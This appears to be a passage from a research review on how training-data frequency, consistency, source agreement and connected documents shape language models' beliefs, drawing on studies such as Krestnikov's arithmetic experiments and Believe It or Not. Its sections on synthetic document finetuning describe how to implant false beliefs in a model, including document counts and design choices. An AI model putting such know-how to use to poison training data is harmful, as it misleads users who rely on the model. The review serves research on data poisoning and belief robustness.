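| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The pairwise test can be misleading. In the smallest models, the correct answer won 72% of pairs even though it had less than a fifth of the probability. At 86 million parameters, the two corpora give closely matching results. A share of 59.0% means odds of about 1.4 to 1, as if each correct solution counted as much as 1.4 random wrong ones. The pairwise test makes the excess over 50% look about four times as large as it is.

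On the corpus with two solutions per problem, Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share on problems from the training data. The effect was harder to find on new problems. In a larger experiment, models were trained on 500,000 texts and tested on about 2,500 problems not in those texts. When the wrong answers were random errors, models built like GPT-2 gave the correct answer a share of 45.5% with 86 million parameters and 51.2% with 413 million. Only models with a newer design, Qwen3, were clearly above 50%, at 56.8% with 418 million parameters and 54.9% with 474 million. When the wrong answers followed one false rule, the correct answer's share was between 49% and 53% for every model.

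Adding evidence against the false rule did little to make models favor correct answers. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov trained models on the rule a × b = a × (b − 1), along with observations that contradicted it. For example, the rule gives 10 × 5 = 40, but the text then reported a count of 50 items. Even when half of the examples included observations, the models predicted correct and false solutions to plain problems about equally well. The false prediction was always too low by exactly a, so a model could learn the discrepancy as one more rule. Some models were trained on text that gave a different excuse for each discrepancy, such as that 5 is prime, which should have made the false system harder to compress. These models still preferred the correct answer in only 48% of pairs.

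Checks that connected one type of problem with another were more promising. With them, the correct answer won 71% of pairs in the smallest models, up from 47%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51%. However, Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain was a real change in preference.

### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper reported that two competing false rules were enough to restore the models' preference for the truth. With one rule, the models preferred the correct answer in 47% of pairs. This rose to 78% when each error followed one of two rules chosen at random, and to 88% with ten rules. Krestnikov took this as evidence that models favor false answers less when they need extra information about which rule applies to which problem.

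The aggregate share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. These were the smallest models, which tend to score too low, but the supposed jump between one rule and two had disappeared. Each additional rule had only split the false side's probability further, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

The description-length argument also failed a more direct test. Krestnikov built four corpora, labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64. The first had a single false rule, and the false system took longer to describe in each later corpus. If models favoured whichever side was easier to compress, the correct answer's share should have risen with each corpus. At 86 million parameters, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, in that order.

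The ladder would have seemed to work if Krestnikov had compared the correct answer only with the one error that the corpus contained for each problem. The figure from that comparison rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. But it leaves out the other errors to which the model gave probability, so it rises as the model splits its probability for wrong answers among more errors.

The first rung is also the one exception to the finding that a single false rule gets half of the probability. There, the correct answer got 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6%, from the smallest models to the largest. A false rule can therefore be perfectly consistent and still get less than half, perhaps because some false rules are harder for a model to learn than the correct one.

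The evidence had also included a correlation across experiments between how often the correct answer won its pair and how much better gzip, a file compressor, compressed correct solutions than wrong ones. Adding rules raised both measures because it made the wrong solutions harder to compress and split the false side's probability. When Krestnikov used the aggregate share instead, the correlation became negative for the five experiments that varied the number of rules, though five points are too few to establish a reversal.

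Random errors get somewhat less than half of the probability and errors that follow one rule usually get about half, but no evidence shows a steady increase between these two extremes.

### Errors that a model can predict

Perhaps the length of the false system matters less than whether a model can predict which error goes with which problem. The ladder could not test this, because the choice of error was unpredictable on every rung. Krestnikov therefore designed errors that varied but were determined by the problem. The false answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, chosen by a rule based on one digit. In other versions, the rule used two or three digits, which made it harder to learn.

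To test whether a model had learned the selection rule, Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the error that the rule selected. A frequency-matching model that had learned nothing of the rule would split the errors' half of the probability equally among ten errors, so it would give the correct answer 10/11, or 91%, in this comparison. One that had fully learned the rule would give it 50%. The results for models with 474 million parameters were 65% for one digit, 89% for two and 92% for three. These models had learned much of the simplest rule and almost nothing of the others.

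With the one-digit rule, the correct answer's share against all possible errors fell below 50%, compared with 54.9% for random errors. Krestnikov found the same pattern in the study's largest models, which had 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, the share rose to about 50%.

So errors do better when a model can predict them, even if they take ten different forms. This fits the definition of internal consistency as predictability more closely than the ladder did, because a model that has learned the rule can work out the false answer to a new problem.

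The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the selected error, 65 to 35, so the result does not show that they preferred the false system. The low share might only mean that the errors made the models less confident about multiplication. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned the mathematics equally well. Predictability does not seem to be the whole explanation either. The models could not predict the errors in the two-digit and three-digit versions, yet these versions held about half of the probability instead of doing as badly as random errors.

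### When one side is more common

When the false rule was consistent, the models preferred whichever type of answer was more common. Krestnikov varied the share of false solutions in the corpus where each problem appears once, using models with 3.5 million parameters. When correct and false solutions were equally common, the models preferred the false answer in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when false solutions made up 60% of the data, 85% at 70%, and 90% at 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false answer.

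These percentages are shares of problems, not probabilities. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair once false solutions were in the majority, even at 51%. The small models were less exact and did not always prefer the majority answer when the majority was narrow.

It took more random errors to have the same influence. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on data with one, two or four random errors for each correct solution. The last column of the table gives the weight of a correct solution, meaning the number of wrong solutions that had the same influence as one correct solution.

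| Random errors per correct solution | Share under frequency matching | Correct answer's share | Weight of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 2.3 |

Wrong solutions tended to be slightly shorter than correct ones, and length affects a solution's probability regardless of whether it is correct. On problems where the lengths matched, the weights were 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. Consistency gave correct solutions extra weight, but not enough to cancel the effect of more frequent errors. When errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the errors together still had 64% of the probability. The correct answer could be the most likely single answer even then, because the errors were divided among different wrong answers.

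The first version of the paper reported that the correct answer won 67% of pairs even when only 10% of solutions were correct. This is no longer evidence of a preference for the truth, because frequency matching would also let the correct answer win whenever the other 90% was evenly divided among more than nine errors.

In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the false documents on each question also agreed with one another. Every false document about the fastest animal, for example, named the tiger. Those models, too, moved towards the more common answer. But no rule connected the false fact about the tiger with the other false facts, so false documents can agree on each question without forming a pattern across questions. Krestnikov's false rules gave consistent answers to each question and also formed a pattern across questions, so it is hard to know how much each contributed to their success.

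### From mathematics to ordinary text

There is a lack of evidence that random errors are weaker in ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or by a fixed scheme in which France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. With the fixed scheme, models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, similar to the result in mathematics.

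With random replacements, the models preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. The paper's first version presented this as a successful replication, but so many replacements were possible that a model matching the training frequencies would have preferred the original in nearly 100% of pairs. Krestnikov then tried to measure the original's share of the total probability across all versions of a paragraph, using paragraphs with a single name. These had an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the original only 1.7% to 5.6% of the probability, so the measure could not detect a preference. A test on web text mixed with mathematics used only pairwise comparisons, and the paper's later version treats the results as descriptive.

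Other features of the experiments limit what they can explain about large language models. Most of the models were tiny by current standards, and the largest was trained only on artificial mathematics, for less than one full pass through the available data. None had post-training. Correct and wrong solutions had the same format, so the models could not link them to different personas. The problems had definite right answers, and Krestnikov did not test opinions or behaviour. The findings come from one researcher, who has published the code and the results of individual runs.

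Real collections of documents contain both kinds of error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) discusses measurements that researchers extract automatically from scientific papers. A scanning mistake usually affects one paper, and the correct values in other papers outnumber it. But if many papers misread a unit in the same way, or copy a wrong value from one another, the error can become the majority. No purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the truth. Researchers who clean such data have to check whether a value is physically possible, or find out where it came from.

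## How agreement with other documents makes a source trusted

In Krestnikov's experiments, correct and wrong solutions looked alike, but real documents contain clues about where they came from, such as a newspaper's name, an encyclopedia's tone or a careless writer's spelling. If documents with a certain clue usually agree with the rest of the training data, a model could learn to give more weight to later documents with the same clue. Two claims that appeared equally often would then influence the model unequally.

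Several research groups tested this idea in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now old. Their experiments covered facts and arithmetic, not opinions or values.

### Conflicting biographies in equal numbers

*Formality is Favored* used 1,000 invented people, each with two conflicting sets of facts about their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. One set went into biographies written like newspaper articles, and the other into biographies written like novels, with openings such as "Once upon a time". Each set appeared in five biographies with different wording. The study fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on all the biographies.

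The model was tested on short, plain sentences that each stated one fact. Each test compared versions in two styles, and the preference score for one style over the other is the share of tests in which the model assigned the first style's version a higher probability.

A model with no preference would score about 50%. Vote-splitting can't distort this comparison, because each fact has only two versions and both appear equally often.

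| Comparison (first style against second) | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The two formal styles tied with each other, as did the two informal ones, and formal beat informal by a moderate margin. The effect varied by type of fact, with the newspaper version beating the novel version in 80.1% of the tests on birth dates but only 55.0% of those on employers. Rewriting the test sentences in the style of a novel left the average almost unchanged, at 64.8%, so the model was not simply favouring text that resembled the test.

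Three other models of about the same size also preferred newspapers to social media, and the preference ranged from 57.2% to 77.3%. Two of these models were Chinese and were tested in Chinese. In the Pythia family of open models, the preference grew with model size.

These scores alone don't show that the model had learned to trust newspapers. When the researchers trained it on one style at a time, with no conflicts, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific prose and ended up more accurate, so formal biographies may just be easier to learn from. A better test needs sources that differ only in how often other documents agree with them.

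### Giving an invented source a record

For that test, the researchers began each biography by attributing it to an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. The model had no prior associations with the newspapers' names.

They also divided the invented people into two sets. Each person in the first set had one biography from group A, a conflicting one from group B, and ten neutral biographies that named no newspaper and each agreed with one of the two. At a ratio of 9:1, nine neutral biographies agreed with A and one with B. Each person in the second set had only two conflicting biographies, one from each group. The researchers measured the model's preference only on this second set.

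When the neutral biographies were split 5:5, the model chose A's version about half the time. It chose A's version for people in the second set more often as the split shifted towards A. The documents about those people were equally balanced at every ratio, so the preference must have come from documents about other people. At 9:1, this preference grew with each pass through the data and levelled off around the tenth.

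In another version, every biography cited the same "Global News", with a volume number below 1,000 for group A and above 1,000 for group B. The model still came to prefer the group that the neutral biographies supported, so the clue did not have to be a recognisable name.

The researchers then applied the method to the styles. Without neutral biographies, the model preferred newspaper style to novel style, as before. The preference disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels 9:1. Ease of learning can't explain the reversal, though it may have contributed to the original preference. The researchers suggest that the original preference arose because formal text agrees with more of the pretraining data. Testing this by changing the pretraining data would have cost too much, so they did not do it.

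In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) had run a similar experiment on a much larger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included descriptions without a source, which matched one of the two accounts. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's account 60% of the time when the unattributed descriptions had matched TechNews for half of the 40 chatbots. This rose to 92% when they had matched it for three quarters, and to 98–100% when they had matched it for nine tenths or more.

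The jump from 75% to 92% does not necessarily mean that the model exaggerated TechNews's record. Even a model whose probabilities match the observed frequencies would choose the majority side every time if it always gave its most likely answer. The experiment also measured only recall. Early results were inconclusive when the researchers tried to make the model behave as the more reliable source had described.

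### A tag that changes later learning

In these experiments, the model could learn a source's record and the disputed facts during the same training run. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. Meta-learning is learning that changes how a model learns afterwards. It is "implicit" here because the researchers used ordinary training rather than a special procedure to produce it.

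The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while separate documents contained questions and answers about xyz, such as one that gave xyz's occupation as queen. Each definition also included one of two tags, which were random strings too. The answers always fitted the person in the definition when it had the first tag, and never when it had the second. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates, while the answers described someone who lived in the UK. The first tag was reliable only in the sense that its definitions agreed with other documents.

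In the second stage, the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on definitions of new strings. Both tags appeared, but no questions or answers showed which definitions were useful. When later asked about the new strings, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce them equally well, but it differed in how far it treated them as true when answering questions.

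Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model's reliance on a definition depended on whether the definition fitted the answers about that string, not on its tag. As the tags became more reliable, they had more effect. At 95% reliability, the model relied more on a contradicted definition with the good tag than on a confirmed definition with the bad one, so a source's general record outweighed the evidence about the particular claim.

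When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind a string, it did better with definitions that had a new third tag than with those that had the reliable tag, an exception they could not explain. The reliable tag did better again when they combined the two stages into one.

The mechanism is uncertain. Before training on either, the researchers compared the gradient of each new definition with the gradients of questions about the same string. The two were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, so an update on the definition would also push the model towards the matching answers. This resembles Chatterjee's argument that similar gradients reinforce one another, but it does not explain how the first stage made them similar. At a higher level, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that a model may infer that a source is reliable because this would explain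 why its other training examples agree with that source.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in Llama 2, GPT-Neo and T5, and saw a weak version in a small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles. They did not test it on ordinary training text.

### Truthful personas

Outside the laboratory, few documents have tags, so a model has to infer what kind of writer produced a text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group these writers into one persona and predict that a writer who is right about one subject will be right about another.

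In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The training and test questions were unrelated. For instance, learning that blood type does not determine personality doesn't help with a question about whether one day's weather says anything about the climate. Even so, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, as scored by an automatic judge, and training on false answers cut it to 10%. Human judges found a similar pattern, with a rise from 32% to 58%. Training on ordinary trivia or search questions did not improve truthfulness.

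Part of the gain may come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of these questions contain a false assumption. On a different set of misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still lowered the score to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues then used artificial arithmetic data to test whether the grouping of writers matters. Each equation began with a symbol for its writer. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly picked one to count as true. In one corpus, writers A and B nearly always used the true meanings of all four operators, and C nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each writer was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between writers. Both corpora also included writers who used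 only three of the operators in the training data.

The experiment tested what the model would predict when these writers used the fourth operator. In the first corpus, the model gave true answers for a writer who had been truthful so far and false answers for one who had been untruthful. The second corpus produced no such pattern. The model even tended to give false answers for the most truthful writer, because the fully observed writer with the most similar record used the false meaning of the fourth operator. True equations were slightly more common in the first corpus, but that can't explain why the model treated the truthful and untruthful writers differently.

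"True" was only a label in this world, so a group of writers who shared the same false meanings would have had the same effect. Simple classifiers could also recover both the true and the false result of an equation from the model's internal activations, whichever writer's symbol came first. The model appears to have computed both results and then output the one that matched the writer.

This effect differs from the one in the biographies. The biography tests named no source, so the model had to favour one version by default. With a persona, the answer depends on the kind of writer the prompt suggests.

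### Trust as frequency counted elsewhere

Both sources make equally many claims about the disputed facts, but a model that matches frequencies could still prefer one of them if it also tracks how often each source agrees with other documents. In the 9:1 biographies, a neutral document agreed with group A nine times out of ten. A model that applied this rate to a new person would give A's version a probability of 0.9, even with one biography on each side. It would be matching the frequency of a pattern across many people.

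The possible effect on a viewpoint's influence is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that sources make mistakes independently. By Bayes' rule, a statement from a source that is right with probability r shifts the log odds of its answer by

ln(r ÷ (1 − r)).

A source can be weighted by the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is 2.20 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time. Six statements from the less accurate sources would therefore outweigh one from the more accurate source. This calculation assumes that the sources are independent, which they are not if they copy one another, and no experiment has shown that language models use these exact weights.

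During training, a model can only learn which sources agree with other documents, because it has no direct way to tell which are right. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy when most of the corpus is accurate, but a widespread error makes every source that repeats it look more reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility this way if they are prevalent enough.

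The invented facts in the biography experiments followed no pattern, so internal consistency did not affect the results. A minority viewpoint might gain trust by appearing in documents that agree with the majority about other things, but it would not gain trust just because its own statements fit together. If the 300 essays defending the clock change ran in newspapers whose election results and train times matched the rest of the corpus, a model might trust them more than 300 comments. No one has tested whether agreement on facts makes a model trust a source's opinions in this way.

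### Evidence from newer models

These training experiments do not seem to have been directly replicated on recent models. The closest large-scale evidence concerns labels on pretraining documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learn more from the same amount of text if each document begins with its website's address. Shortening the address to a suffix such as "org" made the results worse. The paper suggests that models may learn to prioritise useful sources, but also that the labels may simply help them organise the text without any knowledge of its quality.

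*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with URLs performed as well as one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels for educational quality or topic had no noticeable effect, which seemed to be evidence against the first explanation. But *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores did help if they were fine-grained enough. None of these results shows which source a model follows when two conflict.

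*Believe It or Not* (2025) seems to show the opposite for implanted facts. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in synthetic documents made little difference to whether a model accepted their claims. The test's design could explain this. Its documents all supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one. The training data also didn't show one kind of institution agreeing with other documents more often than another. And with 40,000 documents repeating a claim, a modest difference in the weight of each might not show. The biographies and tags, by contrast, gave the model conflicting claims and a record of which sources tended to agree with other documents. A synthetic corpus could still develop its own record of disagreeing with other documents, and the forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* predicts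 that models will treat fabricated documents differently from real ones.

### Source preferences in prompts

Recent models favour some sources over others when conflicting sources appear together in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality. They measured how far the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

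Repetition overturned this ranking, and repeating the text mattered far more than adding sources. When two social media users gave the same table and a government agency gave a conflicting one, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. Showing the same user's table twice had nearly as much effect, at 30.0 points, although it added no new source. When the table appeared once with both users named above it, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favored the government's version.

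Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. Together with a prompt about credibility, the fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while preserving at least 72.5% of the original preference.

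Models can also misuse explicit information about reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which a Gemma model and a Qwen model answered multiple-choice questions after reading another predictor's answer. Both moved towards that answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25%, no better than chance, or as 0%, which should have ruled the answer out.

These results come from models reading documents in a prompt, where they can compare conflicting claims directly and their parameters do not change. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that during training, a model often does not see several documents at once, let alone several on the same subject. It has to carry any record of agreement from one document to the next in its parameters. We therefore cannot use the effect of a repeated table to estimate how many extra documents would overcome a source's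 good record in the training data.

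## How links to other subjects deepen a learned belief

A model trained a thousand times on the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin" can learn to repeat it. But ordinary documents connect Paris with much more than the word "capital". The French president works there, foreign countries keep their embassies there, and historians take its status as the capital for granted. Repeating one sentence doesn't change these connections. Someone who wanted a model to use the false claim could instead write documents from a world in which Berlin is the French capital, with its own embassies, protests and tourist guides.

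Researchers have tried both repeating a claim and spreading it across documents on many related subjects, almost always with facts rather than opinions or behaviour. Repetition can be enough to change a model's direct answers, but documents on related subjects do more to change its reasoning.

### Repeating a false statement

In Tian and Rizoiu's capitals experiment, training on 1,000 false statements per target country reversed nearly all of the models' direct answers. But in a game where a fixed rule picked one of eight cities from a model's yes-or-no answers, false choices were only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more common than after truthful training.

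Frequency alone could explain the direct answers. The training data for the two smallest models also contained 465 true statements about each target. With 1,000 false statements added, 68% of the statements about a country's capital were false, so a model that matched frequencies would always favor the false capital. With 500 added, 52% were false, and the smallest model showed almost no preference. Without the false statements, that model gave the false capitals probabilities per token millions of times lower than the true ones. Adding the false statements made the probabilities nearly equal, even for facts on which the model still favored the true capital.

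The training sentences contained nothing like the game's questions, so nothing linked the false capital to the decisions that depended on it. Models that answered similarly when asked directly differed in how far the falsehood carried over to the game. False choices rose from 0.3% to 2.7% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 3.1% to 13.4% in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's accuracy in the game also fell by 26.4 points, far more than its false choices explain. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can choose a third city.

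Training on the truth afterwards did not always repair the decisions. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones and later trained the same Qwen models on the true statements. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked it on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models without the false training picked it on 88.4% of boards after the same correction. The corrected models rarely picked the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the questions. The collapse depended on how the researchers introduced the false statements, since accuracy after correction was 82.7% when those statements had appeared alongside the true ones.

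### A story that outlasted its number

False claims outside the laboratory often come with a story. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook users wrote that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model three times on text that included 100 passages based on these posts, less than 2% of the tokens. They then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Fifteen of the 36 answers mentioned arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven gave the number of arrests as 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133.

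The number may have faded because nothing else in the text helped to predict it. Models trained on corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged about as often as models trained on the false posts (18 of 36 answers, against 17 of 36), so the number did not fade because it was false. The claim about arrests explains how the fires started and what the police did, so it is relevant to many more questions than the number is.

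In the original posts, the false number and the false story always appeared together. To separate their effects, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either count, 24 or 183, with either description, charges or arrests. The models learned the false story from the description alone. After training on passages about arrests, they claimed there had been arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers with the true count and 8 of 12 with the false one. After training on passages about charges, they never made that claim, even with the false count.

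Decisions based on the number did not improve when the models forgot its exact value. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, and most of them changed to 133. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the right side of two limits, 50 and 100, and found that errors rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Models trained on neutral text ended with 68 errors, often because they also answered 133, so the posts explain only some of the errors. The study covers only one false claim and a few dozen answers per condition.

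### Writing a world around a claim

Synthetic document finetuning supplies causes and consequences for a false claim. *Believe It or Not* starts each claim with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and implications. For example, a writer describing a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law has to decide whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

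A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news stories and academic papers. It proposed specific documents of each type, wrote them, then critiqued and revised each one. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, at a cost of about $80.

The researchers mixed these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and continued training Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, on the mixture. They put a short tag before each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without the web pages and the tag, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

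They did this for 24 false claims, usually one per model, in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the events are too recent |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some documents but no basic knowledge |
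| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but is wrong on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

For comparison, they tried two other methods on the same claims: a system prompt written to convince the model, and AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

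### Testing the depth of a belief

*Believe It or Not* defines belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining, and measures it with tests of generality, robustness and internal representation.

The generality tests used tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. For example, a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen. Models that had learned the claim from documents or a system prompt usually relied on it, even when the connection took several steps of reasoning, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

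To test robustness, the researchers told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it. Models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some egregious claims, and often defended it with details from the universe context. Extra reasoning also made little difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens in a Qwen model.

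The internal tests used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. They did the same with claims from a system prompt, which models soon gave up under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

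In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate true from false claims across many subjects. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all of those set after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five set just before it. However, a probe might detect a claim for reasons other than the model's disbelief. The synthetic documents used unusually many words that express surprise, and the probes seem to have responded to these words.

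Two features of the tests make success look easier than it was. The researchers left ambiguous answers out of the score. The untrained model also already tended to accept the false claims about recent events, because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were surprising, and the false claims denied that they had happened.

### Variety with the number of documents fixed

The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that connected documents succeed where repetition fails. Tian and Rizoiu worked mostly with small models and sentences of 8 to 20 tokens. Even over three passes through the data, their smallest models trained on at most 60,000 tokens about each false capital, less than a three-hundredth of the tokens the Llama model trained on about its claim. The capital of France is also common knowledge, so a false version would count as egregious in *Believe It or Not*.

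The measures also differ. Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, which gave a model no chance to reason. Their rule could also correct one wrong answer. *Believe It or Not* had another model judge whole written responses.

A fairer comparison holds the amount of text fixed. In the synthetic-document experiments, the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, every document paraphrased the universe context. Greater variety had little effect on results for direct questions but greatly improved results on the generality tests.

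The paraphrases already described some causes and consequences, because the universe context did. The gain therefore came from spreading the claim over more document types and situations, which is close to connectedness as defined here. Some of the gain may come from recall rather than reasoning, since a varied set of documents about oven temperatures is more likely to include one about kitchen safety.

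Variety also helps models learn facts that other documents do not contradict. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports diminishing returns from rewriting source documents in many styles, and suggests that this happened because the rewrites kept covering the same topics. When the researchers asked for each rewrite to help answer a specific question, the documents became more varied, and accuracy then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens.

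### Consistency, directness and dose

*Believe It or Not* also tested which qualities of the documents mattered. It started with a poor set, in which some documents contradicted the universe context, mentioned the claim only vaguely or had blanks where names should be. Claude then revised the set with a different goal each time. Removing contradictions or stating the claim more directly made belief much stronger. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

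This seems to favour internal consistency over frequency, but the experiment does not separate their effects, because revising contradictory or vague documents also increased the number of clear statements in favour of the claim. Krestnikov kept the numbers of correct and wrong arithmetic solutions equal, and there inconsistency weakened the errors only slightly.

Changing how credible the sources appeared made little difference, but replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests. That replacement also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the weaker belief is unclear.

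Format mattered somewhat. Synthetic documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, but only when the model trained on both sides. One round of revision improved the documents, but a second did not help.

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find how many were needed to instill a belief. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, models readily believed the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff. Belief in the egregious claims kept growing up to 40,000.

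With the number of training steps fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents several times worked about as well as using all different documents for the more plausible claims. But for one of the egregious claims, cutting the number of unique documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

These document counts come from short training runs in which half of the documents supported the claim. They do not show how many documents would have the same effect when scattered through pretraining, where a model has more time to forget each one and may be trained on far more text opposing the claim.

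### Why some claims stay brittle

The best predictor of success was a claim's prior plausibility, measured as the log probability that the untrained model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this log probability explained about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility was less informative. Larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller ones.

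Basic knowledge is probably hard to override because so much else depends on it. Planets could not keep stable orbits if gravity followed an inverse cube law, so every document that takes the Earth's steady orbit for granted is indirect evidence against such a law. Forty thousand documents asserting the false law can supply new versions of some links between gravity and other facts, but many of the old links survive. A question that depends on one of those can lead the model back to the truth.

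For example, the model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. The experiments do not show how much of this resistance comes from links, because basic facts are also mentioned directly much more often than obscure ones.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found a similar pattern for true facts. They collected 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, such as its prerequisites and implications. For each fact, they calculated

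score = p(correct on the fact) × [p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ]^(1/m),

where each pᵢ is how often the model answered a question about one of the m related facts correctly. They then looked only at facts that a model got right in all 30 attempts, so the scores differed only because of the related facts.

Next, they showed each model other agents giving the wrong answer or discussing a misleading alternative. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. The other three models showed similar differences. So even among facts a model always got right when asked directly, it held some answers much more firmly than others.

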